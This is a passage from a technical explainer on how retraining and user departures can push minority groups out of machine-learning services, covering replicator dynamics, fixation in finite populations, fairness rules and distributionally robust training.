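Hashimoto and colleagues apply the condition to their example in which A's members have the value −1, B's have the value 1, and the model must give everyone the same number, $\theta$. They first use squared loss, $(\theta-Z)^2$ for a user with value $Z$. The best $\theta$ is then the average value of current users. When the groups are equal in size, it is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1.

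If one percentage point of share moves from B to A, the average moves by 0.02 towards −1. A's loss falls by about 0.04 and B's rises by about 0.04, so $\rho=4$. The formula gives the same answer, since the gradients are 2 and −2, the curvature is 2, and $(2^2+2^2)/2=4$. (Hashimoto and colleagues print the curvature as 1/2, but their result of 4 requires 2.)

For retention they choose $\nu(x)=e^{-x}$, so at a loss of 1 about 37% of users stay. The right-hand side of the condition is

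$$\frac{2(1-e^{-1})}{e^{-1}}=2(e-1)\approx3.4.$$

Since 4 is greater than 3.4, the even split is unstable, and a small excess grows by about 10% a round.

With this retention function, nobody leaves when the loss is zero, so retention is not capped below one and the floor on shares does not hold. As A takes over, its loss tends to zero and its headcount keeps growing each round by almost the number of its own arrivals. B's headcount settles at about 1.02 times its own arrivals per round, since nearly everyone in B leaves right away. After a thousand rounds, B has roughly 0.1% of users, and its share is still falling. If 2% of users also left each round for unrelated reasons, B's share would settle at about 2%.

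More demanding users can make the even split more stable. If retention were $e^{-2x}$, so that users reacted twice as strongly to any given loss, the right-hand side would rise to about 6.4 and the even split would be stable. About 86% of users would then leave each round, so most of those present would be newcomers, split evenly between the groups.

Median estimation replaces the squared loss with the distance $|\theta-Z|$. The best answer then jumps to −1 as soon as A has one extra member, which drops A's loss to 0 and raises B's to 2. Because an arbitrarily small change in shares causes a large change in losses, $\rho$ is in effect infinite. No retention function that falls with loss can stabilise the even split, whatever the turnover.

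### Equal arrivals in the two-group example

Suppose $m$ newcomers from each group join the two-group example every round, and users leave at a rate equal to their group's error. If $e$ is the lowest possible error and $c$ is the cost of compromise, the errors under the best setting are

$$R_A=e+c(1-p)^2,\qquad R_B=e+cp^2,$$

with $e=0.02$ and $c=0.2$ in the original example. When changes from round to round are small, A's share $p$ follows

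$$\frac{dp}{dt}=(2p-1)\left[c\,p(1-p)-\frac{m}{N}\right],$$

where $N$ is the total headcount. The first term in the brackets is the effect of retraining, which pushes the shares away from an even split. The second is the effect of newcomers, which pulls them back. Newcomers have a stronger effect when the service has few existing users.

At an even split, the average error is $e+c/4$. Arrivals match departures when $N=2m/(e+c/4)$, so $m/N$ is half the average error. Retraining is stronger than newcomers if $c/4>(e+c/4)/2$, which simplifies to

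$$e<\frac{c}{4}.$$

Hashimoto and colleagues' condition gives the same threshold, since here $\rho=c$ and the right-hand side is $2e+c/2$. The even split is stable at or above the threshold and unstable below it.

When $e$ is below $c/4$, there are two other resting states, where $p(1-p)=e/c$. With the original numbers, $p(1-p)=0.1$, so the population settles with about 89% in one group and 11% in the other. If arrivals are equal, the group that starts ahead stays ahead. The table assumes that A starts ahead and that 100 people from each group join every round.

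| Lowest possible error, $e$ | B's eventual share | A's users | B's users | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 667 | 667 | 15.0% |
| 5% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 4% | 27.6% | 1,809 | 691 | 14.5% |
| 2% | 11.3% | 4,436 | 564 | 17.7% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 9,472 | 528 | 18.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 99,497 | 503 | 19.9% |

Better technology can raise the smaller group's error. When the lowest possible error falls from 5% to 2%, B's error rises from 10.0% to 17.7%. Members of A now stay much longer, so they accumulate and the operator fits the model to them. If the groups' shares stayed equal, the same improvement would reduce everyone's error.

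B's share of current users also understates how many people the poor service affects. In the 2% row, a member of A stays for about 44 rounds on average and a member of B for fewer than six. Half the people who ever try the service belong to B, although B makes up only about a ninth of its users at any moment.

Departures unrelated to the model help keep the split even. If another 4% of each group left every round, for example because they changed phones, the 2% in the condition would become 6%, above the 5% threshold. In the invitation model, a leaving rate common to both groups had no effect on their shares. Here it matters because newcomers, half from each group, replace the people who leave.

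The balance of newcomers can reverse a group's initial lead. In the original example, if A supplies more than about 58% of arrivals, it ends up as the larger group even if B starts with nearly all the users. With 60% of arrivals, A settles at about 93% of users. A smaller advantage in arrivals may not overcome B's head start. In simulations with one decision rule for both groups, Zhang and colleagues also found that the group with more arrivals could end up as a small minority, though their groups differed in their data as well as in their numbers.

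Equal arrivals from both groups also restore balance where retraining alone favoured neither group. When the operator can choose only a model specialised for A, one specialised for B, or a compromise, newcomers move any split between 25% and 75% towards 50–50. But if A already dominates and the operator uses A's specialist, B's members leave 11 times as fast as A's, and the population can stay at about 92% A.

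### Exclusion and marginalisation

According to Theorem 1, only single-group states are stable under the best possible training. The two-group example with arrivals also uses the best possible training, but it always keeps both groups. Both results hold because Theorem 1 only covers cases where the shares stop changing only at Nash equilibria, where all the remaining groups have equal accuracy. With arrivals, the shares can stop changing even when accuracy is unequal. When A has 89% of users and B has 11%, the model is 97.7% accurate for A and 82.3% for B, but the shares stay the same because newcomers replace those who leave.

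Arrivals also violate positive correlation, the condition that users shift on balance towards better-served groups. If the service has 5,000 users, 95% of them in group A, group B's share rises even though the model is far less accurate for B. Saig and Rosenfeld say they assume there are no outside forces that could prevent extinction.

When new users keep arriving, an audit of current users would therefore find a permanent accuracy gap instead of none. In the example, the gap is more than 15 percentage points.

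Saig and Rosenfeld describe the inflow in Hashimoto and colleagues' model as strong and balanced, and say that the earlier paper's stability guarantees depend on it. In the two-group example, however, the absolute number of newcomers doesn't affect the final shares. Halving arrivals from both groups halves every headcount but leaves the split at 89% and 11%. A service that relies on newcomers shrinks until they are again a substantial part of its population, so even a tiny inflow eventually prevents exclusion.

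B's share falls further if existing users also bring in new ones. Suppose each member recruits new members of the same group at a constant rate of 1% a round. This offsets half of the 2% minimum leaving rate, and B's eventual share falls from 11% to 5%, as in the row for $e=1\%$. If the recruitment rate is 2% or more, A's headcount grows without limit, so the same 100 newcomers from each group make up a smaller and smaller fraction of users, and B's share tends to zero. A group is therefore excluded only if the service can sustain itself without outside arrivals, or at least if its favored members almost never leave.

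### When a bad reputation reduces arrivals

The floor also depends on people continuing to try a service that has worked badly for others like them. Hashimoto and colleagues extend their instability condition to arrivals that fall as a group's loss rises, but this says only whether a balance is stable, and provides no floor. Zhang and colleagues consider arrivals equal to $m_k$ times a factor $q_k$ that depends on the operator's decisions. The resting headcount becomes

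$$N_k=\frac{q_k\,m_k}{1-\nu_k},$$

so a group that the model serves badly can lose twice, with fewer people joining and more leaving.

A mild effect on reputation makes little difference. If arrivals in the two-group example are proportional to accuracy, B's eventual share falls from 11.3% to about 8.8%, and the even split is stable only if the lowest possible error is above about 6.3%, rather than 5%.

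A group can still disappear if its error discourages new arrivals strongly enough. Suppose arrivals fall steadily as a group's error rises and stop at 15%. B's error passes that level once A has about 81% of users. From then on nobody new joins B, its remaining members leave, and its share tends to zero. Any initial lead for A eventually produces this outcome. A group's share stays above a positive minimum only if some minimum number of new users keeps joining even when its reputation is at its worst.

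In *Stay or Stray*, a group's arrival rate rises a little after the model classifies one of its members correctly and falls a little after an error, so on average it rises if the model is right about the group more than half the time. When the average features of the two groups point in sufficiently opposite directions, one linear rule can serve both, and both rates rise to their maximum. Otherwise, the result can depend on the mix of potential users outside the service. In one simulated case, the threshold for the popular group's share of potential users was 35%. Both groups kept arriving when that share was 25%, but the niche group stopped arriving when it was 50%.

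The threshold also moves as the arrival rates change. In another simulation, the popular group made up 50% of potential users and the threshold started at 53%, so both groups' rates rose at first. Then the threshold fell to 49%, and the niche group's rate began to drop towards zero. Since the rates change only when someone arrives, a group whose rate has reached zero cannot recover, even if the model later improves.

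Newcomers may also resemble current users because people hear about a service from friends. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* gives an example with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. Each round, 60% of the first group and 50% of the second leave, and new users immediately replace them. A newcomer's chance of belonging to each group equals that group's current share. The total stays at 1,000, but if $p$ is the first group's share, its expected change per round is $-0.1\,p(1-p)$. This is the replicator equation with a constant disadvantage of 0.1. The expected change is zero only when $p$ is zero or one, so the small minority left at the end of the tutorial's example would keep shrinking towards zero.

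## How long does exclusion take, and what does chance do?

If users join only by invitation, Theorem 1 predicts that one group will end up with nearly all of them, but not how long this will take. Saig and Rosenfeld point out that the speed depends on the assumed rule for users' behavior. If everyone responded to errors half as quickly, each group's decline would take twice as long, and all four claims of the theorem would still hold. Estimating the time therefore requires a specific rule, and the replicator equation is the easiest to work with.

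### The ratio between two shares

Dividing the replicator equation by $p_k$ gives the growth rate of the share's logarithm, a form that appears in *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025):

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln p_k=F_k-\bar F.$$

Subtracting the equation for group B from the one for group A removes the average:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}=F_A-F_B.$$

The logarithm of the ratio between two shares therefore changes at a rate equal to the accuracy gap, however many other groups there are. Since the gap can't exceed 1, the ratio can grow by at most a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. B's share may become tiny, but it never reaches zero. The replicator equation guarantees this, but the conditions of Theorem 1 don't. They would also allow a share to fall at a rate proportional to its square root, in which case it would reach zero in finite time.

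In the two-group example, suppose A starts with 60% of the users and the operator keeps the initial model. The gap stays at 0.04. For A to reach 99%, the ratio must rise from 1.5 to 99, which takes $\ln(99/1.5)/0.04$, or about 105 units of time. With continuous retraining the gap widens as A grows, and solving the equation shows that

$$\frac{(2p-1)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

grows in proportion to $e^{0.2t}$. This quantity is 0.167 at $p=0.6$ and 97 at $p=0.99$, so the same change takes about 32 units.

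| A's share, starting from 60% | Units of time with retraining | Units of time with the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 13 | 25 |
| 90% | 19 | 45 |
| 99% | 32 | 105 |
| 99.9% | 43 | 163 |

Retraining makes little difference at first and a large difference later, because the first model is the same with or without it. If A starts at 51%, it takes about 55 units to reach 99% with retraining, and the first 23 only bring it to 60%. Starting at 50.1%, which makes the initial lead ten times smaller, adds another 23 units.

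### From units to days

In the invitation model, one unit of time is $1/(La)$ days, where $L$ is the number of predictions a day and $a$ is the chance that a correct prediction leads to an invitation. The next table assumes three predictions a day.

| Invitations per correct prediction | One unit | 60% to 99%, with retraining | 51% to 99%, with retraining | 60% to 99%, initial model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
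| 1 in 1,000 | 333 days | 29 years | 50 years | 96 years |
| 1 in 50 | 17 days | 530 days | 2.5 years | 4.8 years |

The same theorem thus covers a change that an operator could watch happen and one that would outlast most companies.

The leaving rate does not affect these times, but it does affect whether they are plausible. With one invitation per 50 correct predictions and a 1% chance of leaving at each interaction, a service that began with 1,000 users would have nearly two billion after 530 days. To keep the service roughly the same size, departures must balance invitations, and the average user then stays for slightly more than one unit of time. Going from 60% to 99% therefore takes about 30 average stays. That is decades if people typically use the service for a year, and less than two years if they typically leave within three weeks.

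These figures also assume that nothing else changes. Over 29 years an operator would probably replace the whole class of models several times, and each new class could lose a different amount of accuracy by compromising between the groups.

### Chance in the training sample

An even split is an equilibrium in the two-group example, but sampling noise alone will push the shares away from it. Suppose the operator retrains once per unit of time on 1,000 examples and chooses the setting that suits the sample's mix of groups. The number of examples from A will typically differ from 500 by about 16. That gives one group a lead of about 0.6 percentage points until the next training run, and its share rises slightly. Later samples push the shares in either direction, but retraining amplifies any existing imbalance. One group typically reaches 99% after about 70 units. A sample of 100,000 would make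 the noise ten times smaller, but like a smaller initial lead, this would only delay the outcome, by about 23 units.

A group that is already rare may be missing from the sample. If B has 0.1% of the users, the chance that 1,000 independent examples include none from B is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. There is also a 26% chance that they include two or more from B, giving it at least twice its proper weight.

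In the two-group example, it hardly matters whether a training sample omits B, because at a 0.1% share the best model is already fitted almost entirely to A. Accuracy for B is 78.04% if the sample includes B at exactly that share and 78% if it omits B. Missing a group does more harm when the class of models is rich enough to handle each accent separately. A few recordings might then be enough to serve the minority much better without reducing accuracy for the majority, but more than a third of training runs would include none. Keeping old recordings would largely prevent this, though Saig and Rosenfeld's model doesn't allow it.

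### Chance in who joins and leaves

The replicator equation treats users as a continuous quantity. With a million users and A starting at 60%, B's headcount falls to one after about 78 units, and the equation then predicts fractions of a person. Adding random shocks to a group's growth, such as a month of bad publicity, doesn't fix this. *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* (2009) proves that shares that start above zero stay above zero in a replicator equation with such shocks. But they can become small quickly. *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* proves, under a condition on the size of the shocks, that if one option does worse than another against every mix of the population, the chance that it still has more than any given share falls exponentially with time. The worse-served group under a frozen model is such an option.

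A group can die out entirely only in a model that counts individual people. The Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, keeps the number of individuals fixed. For a service, this could mean that whenever a randomly chosen user leaves, another user invites a replacement from their own group, and members of better-served groups are more likely to do the inviting. Once a group has no members, nobody can invite anyone into it, so the group can't return. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) explains that, with probability one, a single group eventually replaces all the others, which biologists call fixation.

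The group that the replicator equation favors does not always win. Antal and Scheuring's *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* gives a formula for each side's chance of winning. For the two-group example, with the best possible model always in use, the formula gives B the following chances of taking over when it starts behind.

| Number of users | B starts with 49% | B starts with 40% |
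|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 26% | Less than one in a billion |
| 100,000 | 2% | Practically zero |
| 1,000,000 | Less than one in a billion | Practically zero |

A two-point lead among 1,000 users is therefore little better than a coin toss. Among a million users, the same lead is practically decisive.

Chance can also eliminate a group that would always win under the replicator equation. Suppose B's data are so noisy that even a model fitted entirely to B is less accurate for B (0.75) than for A (0.78). Under the equation, A then takes over from any positive starting share. In a large finite population, however, Antal and Scheuring's result implies that a single A user has only a $1-0.75/0.78$ chance, about 4%, of founding a group that takes over. The chance is low because A's advantage is small and the first user may well leave before inviting anyone.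 It rises to 32% with ten A users at the start and 98% with a hundred.

In a growing service, a group's share can tend to zero without the group ever dying out. In the invitation model with $a=0.02$ and an accuracy of 0.78 for B, invitations outnumber departures if the leaving rate is 1.0% per interaction, and a group of ten then has about a 1% chance of ever disappearing. At a leaving rate of 1.7%, departures outnumber invitations and extinction is certain. With 100 members left and three predictions a day, the group has an even chance of dying out within about 610 days. The expected headcount would take almost 1,100 days to fall to one, because a few cases in which the group lasts much longer raise the average.

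### How long can a stable mixture last?

Antal and Scheuring also calculated how long fixation takes. They started with one individual of a new type in a population of $N$ and averaged over the cases in which the new type took over. Each step in their model replaces one individual, so dividing the number of steps by $N$ gives the number of times the whole population turns over.

| Type of game | Replacements | Complete turnovers |
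|---|---|---|
| At least one single-type state is stable | About $N\ln N$ | About $\ln N$ |
| Neither type has an advantage | About $N^2$ | About $N$ |
| Only a mixture is stable | Exponential in $N$ | Exponential in $N$ |

The first row includes cases with two stable states, like the two-group example. In these cases, a lone member of B is extremely unlikely to displace a large population of A. If it succeeds, it does so quickly, because a slow attempt would almost certainly fail. Successful takeovers take the same average time in both directions, even when one type is far more likely to succeed than the other.

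Groups that share the same best model and the same accuracy, such as people born in odd and even years, belong in the second row. Among a million users, random drift would take about a million turnovers to eliminate one of these two groups. If the average stay is a year, that is about a million years, so this kind of extinction has no practical importance.

The third row covers the stable coexistence that imperfect training can produce. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) describes how the shares in such populations fluctuate around the stable mixture until a long enough run of luck eliminates one group. In the earlier example with one nearest neighbour, 20% noise and an 80/20 imbalance, the expected time to extinction roughly doubles with every 50 additional users once the population is large. A thousand more users multiply that time by more than a million,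 so the mixture is effectively permanent in a service of ordinary size. Among 100 users, however, the pull back towards an even split adds little protection. Antal and Scheuring likewise found that when the pull towards a mixture is weak, a small population can reach fixation faster than it would by neutral drift.

Extinction is permanent only if nobody joins from outside, since steady arrivals keep a group's share above a floor. For very rare arrivals, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) uses a standard approximation in which the population nearly always consists of one type and occasionally switches when a newcomer's type takes over. If A has all 100 places in the two-group example, a single B newcomer has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of causing a switch. With 1,000 places, the chance is negligible.

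### A collapse after 300 rounds

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, random fluctuations upset the balance between two groups of equal size. Each group consisted of points in a plane, drawn from Gaussian distributions. One straight line could classify both groups accurately, but the best line for either group alone was only 50% accurate for the other. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more every round, while losing a fraction of its users equal to its error rate. Each round, the researchers fitted a new logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the current data.

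In most of the ten simulation runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The only randomness came from the training samples, whose size and composition varied from round to round. Each model's errors directly determined the expected headcounts.

Newcomers may partly explain the long delay, because their balancing effect weakens as existing users accumulate. In the two-group example with equal arrivals, if each group starts with one round's worth of newcomers, the even split is stable for about the first 16 rounds. After that, the effect of retraining outweighs that of the newcomers, and small imbalances begin to grow. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, both groups began with high accuracy, so few people left and the population could keep growing for much longer.

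The finding of "nearly no samples" from the losing group after 500 rounds can only be true in relative terms, because a thousand new members still join that group every round. If the model's accuracy on this group is 50%, half its members leave each round and its headcount settles at 2,000. The winning group can have at most 501,000 users by then, even if none ever left, so the losing group would still make up about 0.4% of the total. If the winning group's error rate were 1%, it would have about 100,000 users, and the losing group would make up about 2% of the total. A sample of all users would include roughly 2,000 people from the losing group, which is plenty to show that the model fails them if the operator can identify them.

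### Can the speed of retraining change the winner?

With two groups and an oracle classifier, the retraining schedule usually affects only how long exclusion takes. The group that is ahead grows between training runs, and the next model can't reverse its lead. Group A's share rises from 60% to 99% in about 32 time units with continuous retraining, 40 with retraining every 10 units, and 105 with no retraining.

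An operator who could foresee the outcome might deploy the final model immediately. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on models that change the data they are used on, warns that when people adapt gradually, a model suited to the eventual equilibrium is not the best one on the way there. In the two-group example, deploying A's ideal model at the start lowers accuracy from 93.2% to 90%. But B then leaves faster, so A reaches 99% in 21 time units instead of 32. After about four units, measured accuracy is higher than it would have been with continuous retraining, so an operator who judged the decision by later accuracy would think it had been right.

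The speed of retraining can decide which group remains if the first model doesn't suit the first users. Suppose A has 60% of the users, but the operator launches with a model from another market, set at $s=0.9$. It is 81.8% accurate for A and 97.8% for B, so A starts to shrink. The operator then gradually moves the setting towards the best one for current users. If closing half the remaining distance takes less than about two units of time, A keeps its majority long enough to recover. If it takes longer, B becomes the majority and A disappears. With three predictions a day and one invitation per 50 correct predictions, the threshold is about five weeks.

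With three groups, even a well-matched first model does not always determine which group wins. In the earlier example with 78% A, 2% B and 20% C, the first model is most accurate for B, but retraining soon shifts the advantage to A. B could win if the operator delayed retraining until B had outgrown A. Since the first model is only 0.13 percentage points more accurate for B than for A, this would take almost 2,900 time units, or about 130 years at the faster invitation rate.

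*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* found a larger effect in a different setting, where banks adjust their lending standards while applicants decide whether to improve their finances or fake their applications. Multiplying the banks' speed of adjustment by a constant changes which starting points lead to which resting state, but not the resting states themselves or their stability. When banks adjusted five times as fast, the fraction of starting points that led to moderate standards and widespread faking, the outcome the banks like least, rose from 30% to 52%. In earlier work by Zrnic and colleagues, faster updating by a single decision-maker reduced the risk for both sides. The paper suggests that competition among several banks may explain the difference. Neither result concerns groups of users disappearing, but both show that stability alone doesn't determine where a population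 ends up.

Slow retraining can also destabilise a mixture that would otherwise last. Alboszta and Miękisz, in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, studied populations that respond to payoffs from some time ago. For a service, this corresponds to a model trained on users from that earlier date. If A has grown since then, the old model may still favor A, and A's share can overshoot the stable mixture before a newer model pushes it back. If the delay is short, the population still settles at the mixture. In the continuous version of the equation, the mixture becomes unstable when the delay exceeds

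$$\frac{\pi}{2k},$$

where $k$ is the rate at which a small disturbance would shrink without any delay. In the nearest-neighbour example $k$ is about 0.018, so the training data would have to be about 88 units old. That is four years at the faster invitation rate and 80 at the slower one. The source of the delay matters too. Alboszta and Miękisz prove that if the model is up to date but new members take time to join after an invitation, the mixture remains stable however long the delay.

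## Can training or fairness rules keep every group?

Saig and Rosenfeld prove that all groups still present at a Nash equilibrium have the same expected accuracy, whatever the training method. So once the groups' shares have settled, an operator who wants to keep every group learns very little by checking whether the service is equally accurate for all of them.

The two-group example has three equilibria, and all of them pass the test. At the even split, accuracy is 93% for both groups. In the other two, accuracy is 98% for the only group left, and there is no second group to compare it with. An auditor who looked only at current users would rank the two services that had lost a group above the one that had kept both. The auditor would need test data from former users to detect the loss.

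Equal expected accuracy is also a weak guarantee for the groups that remain. The expectation is over training runs, so a service that alternated between A's specialist model and B's would give each group the same average accuracy, 88%, even though neither model treated them equally. Two groups can also have the same accuracy but suffer different kinds of error. And if one group needs more accuracy to stay, equilibrium equalises fitness rather than accuracy. When A's users require 5 percentage points more than B's, the mixed equilibrium has an accuracy of 95.2% for A and 90.2% for B.

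### Rules that equalise something else

A fairness rule makes the operator equalise some statistic across groups in every round. Zhang and colleagues studied classifiers that give each person a score and compare it with a threshold, which may differ between groups. The operator chooses the two thresholds with the lowest average error among those that satisfy one of these rules:

- Both groups have the same threshold.
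- Both groups have the same rate of positive decisions, such as loan approvals. This is called statistical parity.
- Both groups have the same false positive rate, which is the fraction of true negatives that the classifier wrongly labels positive. Zhang and colleagues call this equal opportunity, a name that can also refer to other error rates.

Under each rule, raising one group's threshold means raising the other's too. The rules generally don't allow the pair of thresholds that would be ideal for both groups, so the operator has to compromise. As A's share grows, the best compromise moves towards A's ideal threshold and away from B's. This produces the feedback that Zhang and colleagues call the monotonicity condition and assume in their theorem on shrinking groups. They prove that all three rules meet the condition if users leave because of errors and the score distributions are fixed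 and sufficiently well separated.

A fairness rule can even create a conflict between groups where none existed. Suppose a spam filter can recognise spam perfectly, and spam makes up 60% of group A's mail and 30% of group B's. With no rule, the filter makes no errors for anyone. If the operator must block the same fraction of each group's mail, it can block 60% and wrongly block 30% of B's mail, or block 30% and deliver half of A's spam. Either choice gives one group an error rate of 30% and the other none. The average error is lowest when the larger group has none, so the smaller group shrinks.

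Equalising the rates of both types of error doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate mail and misses 20% of spam, for both groups. If 80% of A's mail is legitimate but only 20% of B's, A's overall error rate is 8% and B's is 17%. An operator with mostly A users will choose a threshold that protects legitimate mail, because most of the mail is legitimate. As A's share grows, the operator will adjust the threshold to block even less legitimate mail, and the filter will miss more spam.

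The right rule depends on why people leave. If loan applicants leave when a lender rejects them, a perfectly accurate lender will lose more of the group with fewer qualified applicants, while equal approval rates would retain both groups equally. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* discusses earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which lending policies meant to help a disadvantaged group harm it in the long run. If lenders approve more members of the group for loans they can't repay, those members' credit scores fall.

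In simulations where users left because of errors, Zhang and colleagues found that one group came to dominate under all three rules. Under some rules, a small change in arrivals led to a very different final mix of groups. They also tracked each group's share in simulations based on census income data. According to the literature review in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of this field is that imposing fairness in each round may not produce fairness over the whole period and can harm the disadvantaged group.

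### Making the error rates equal

Zhang and colleagues also considered a rule they call equalised loss, which gives both groups the same overall error rate. If users leave because of errors, both groups then leave at the same rate, and the ratio of their sizes approaches the ratio of their arrivals.

This result is easy to check. Let $x_k=N_k/m_k$ be group $k$'s headcount divided by its arrivals per round. If both groups retain the same fraction $\nu$ of their users, then

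$$x_k(t+1)=\nu\,x_k(t)+1.$$

Each round multiplies the difference between $x_A$ and $x_B$ by $\nu$. If some users always leave, the difference tends to zero. If nobody leaves, the difference stays constant while $x_A$ and $x_B$ grow without limit, so it becomes negligible relative to them. In both cases, $N_A/N_B$ tends to $m_A/m_B$.

The rule therefore preserves the mix of arrivals, which may be far from equal. If nine in ten newcomers belong to A, A ends up with 90% of the users. Without arrivals, the shares stay where they were when the rule took effect. The result also requires both groups to respond to errors in the same way. If A's members leave more readily at the same error rate, A's share of users will be smaller than its share of arrivals.

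Equalising errors can also make the service worse for one group without helping the other. Suppose each group has its own setting, and the noisier group B can reach at most 88% accuracy. Each round, 100 people from each group join, and users leave at a rate equal to their group's error.

| | A's error | B's error | A's users | B's users | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting for each group | 2% | 12% | 5,000 | 833 | 14% |
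| Lowest equal error | 12% | 12% | 833 | 833 | 50% |

B's share rises from 14% to 50% only because the operator drives away more than 4,000 members of A. B gains no users and no accuracy. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) likewise warns that fairness methods can narrow a gap by making the better-off group worse off.

For more complicated behavior, Zhang and colleagues propose that the operator first model how decisions affect arrivals and departures, then look for decisions under which the headcounts settle at a ratio as close as possible to that of the underlying arrivals. Because the method is based only on where the headcounts settle, the groups' shares can be far from the target before then, as they were at the start of the simulations.

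### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach is to minimise the highest error rate of any group. In the two-group example this gives $s=0.5$, with 93% accuracy for both groups, because moving the setting in either direction would reduce accuracy for one of them. The groups' shares of users don't affect this choice. If A has 90% of the users, ordinary training reaches an overall accuracy of 96.2%, so protecting B lowers overall accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. If A has 60%, the reduction is only 0.2 points.

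Because both groups have the same accuracy, their shares stop changing. A 90–10 split stays 90–10, and if a few more people join group A, nothing moves the shares back. The population returns to an even split only if equal numbers from both groups keep arriving.

When 100 users from each group arrive per round, each group settles at about 1,430 users under worst-group training. Under ordinary training, A would have 4,436 and B 564. Worst-group training more than doubles the number of users in B and cuts B's error from 17.7% to 7%, but the service has 43% fewer users overall.

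Sometimes even this approach can't keep a group. Suppose B's data are so noisy that no model can be more than 75% accurate for B. The operator minimises B's error by fitting the model entirely to B, but that model is 78% accurate for A, so A's share still grows. Eventually nearly all the users belong to A and use a model fitted to B, which gives them 78% accuracy instead of the 98% they could have had.

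### Robust training without group labels

To train for the worst-served group, the operator needs to know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted a method for services that don't collect this information, so they used distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The operator minimises the highest average loss over many reweighted versions of the data, rather than the average loss on the current data. If one of those versions gives all the weight to a neglected group, a low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss for that group, even if the operator doesn't know the group exists.

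The first step is to decide how much reweighting to allow. Every example starts with a weight of 1, and $w_i$ is the new weight of example $i$. The new weights must still average 1. The chi-square divergence is the average of $(w_i-1)^2$, and a chi-square ball of radius $r$ contains every reweighting for which this average is at most $r$.

Now suppose the smallest group has a share $m$. To consider that group alone, the operator would give its examples a weight of $1/m$ and everyone else's a weight of 0. If the groups' data don't overlap, the divergence is

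$$m\left(\frac1m-1\right)^2+(1-m)=\frac1m-1.$$

Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of $(1/m-1)^2$, which is large enough when $m$ is at most one-half, but larger than necessary when $m$ is below one-half. For a group with 20% of the users, their radius is 16, although 4 would be enough. A radius of 16 allows all the weight to go to any 6% of the examples, so the method is more cautious than the choice of 20% suggests.

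The operator doesn't have to search through these reweightings. For a model with loss $\ell$, the highest average loss within the ball equals the lowest value, over all cut-offs $\eta$, of

$$\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\left[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\right]}+\eta,$$

where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which an example's loss exceeds the cut-off, or zero if it doesn't. (Hashimoto and colleagues print $\sqrt{1+2r}$, which gives a higher but still valid upper limit.) In practice the operator can follow this procedure:

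1. Choose $m$, the smallest share to protect, and calculate the radius.
2. Choose a cut-off $\eta$.
3. Train the model to minimise the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$.
4. Repeat with other cut-offs and keep the model with the lowest value of the formula.

Examples with a loss below the cut-off have no effect on training. Each example above the cut-off has influence in proportion to how far its loss exceeds it, so the examples with the highest losses count the most.

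### What robust training achieved in simulation

Hashimoto and colleagues tested robust training on their simulation with two groups of points in a plane. Ordinary training usually failed one group after about 300 rounds. Robust training, with $m=0.2$ and a resulting cut-off of 0.95, kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%. In a separate test, accuracy for the minority was still 75% when that group made up only 1% of the data. They also tested the method with people using an autocomplete tool.

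Equal numbers from each group joined this simulation every round, so newcomers also helped restore the balance. In another simulation with arrivals, three groups each preferred a different answer. The only stable states under ordinary training had one dominant group, whereas the only stable state under robust training was an equal mix.

Hashimoto and colleagues' guarantee that a group with a low enough loss keeps a share above $m$ can be very conservative. In the two-group example with equal arrivals, at least 2% of users leave each round. To guarantee B a 10% share, its error must stay at or below 10%, which worst-group training achieves. To guarantee 20%, the error must be at most 5%, which no single setting can achieve for both groups. Yet B ends up with half the users under worst-group training.

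The method also needs a loss that measures how wrong each prediction is. If predictions count only as right or wrong, the worst reweighting shifts weight onto the wrong ones, whichever group they come from. The worst-case loss then depends only on the total number of errors, so robust training ranks models as ERM does or, if the radius is large enough, treats them as equally bad. The researchers avoided this by training with the logistic loss, which gives a confident mistake a higher loss than a narrow one.

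### Mistakes that look like a minority

A high loss may mean that a model serves someone badly, or just that the example has the wrong label. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training recordings come from a neglected minority and have a loss of 1.5 each, while another 200 have wrong transcripts and a loss of 4 each. With a cut-off of 1, each minority recording has an excess of 0.5 and each mislabelled one an excess of 3. The 200 mislabelled recordings therefore have more influence on the model than the 1,000 minority recordings, with a total excess of 600 against 500.

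Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this objection. Statisticians usually make a method robust by giving less weight to outliers, whereas DRO gives them more. An attacker could damage the model by adding examples that resemble a badly served minority. Even without bad data, a group with a low average loss may include a few people with very high losses, and DRO may then give those people too much weight and a group that is worse off on average too little. For these reasons the researchers consider DRO unsuitable for high-stakes fairness decisions such as lending, where the groups it protects may not match those that have historically faced discrimination.

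Group labels help in other settings too. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines a common method for improving a neural network's accuracy on its worst-served group, in which engineers retrain only the final layer on data held back for this purpose. The researchers varied the ratio of minority to majority examples without changing the total, and found that accuracy for the worst-served group depended strongly on this ratio. They concluded that methods without group labels probably can't do better than retraining on a set balanced by group, which requires the labels. Their datasets were fixed, with no users joining or leaving.

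### Penalties that slow exclusion

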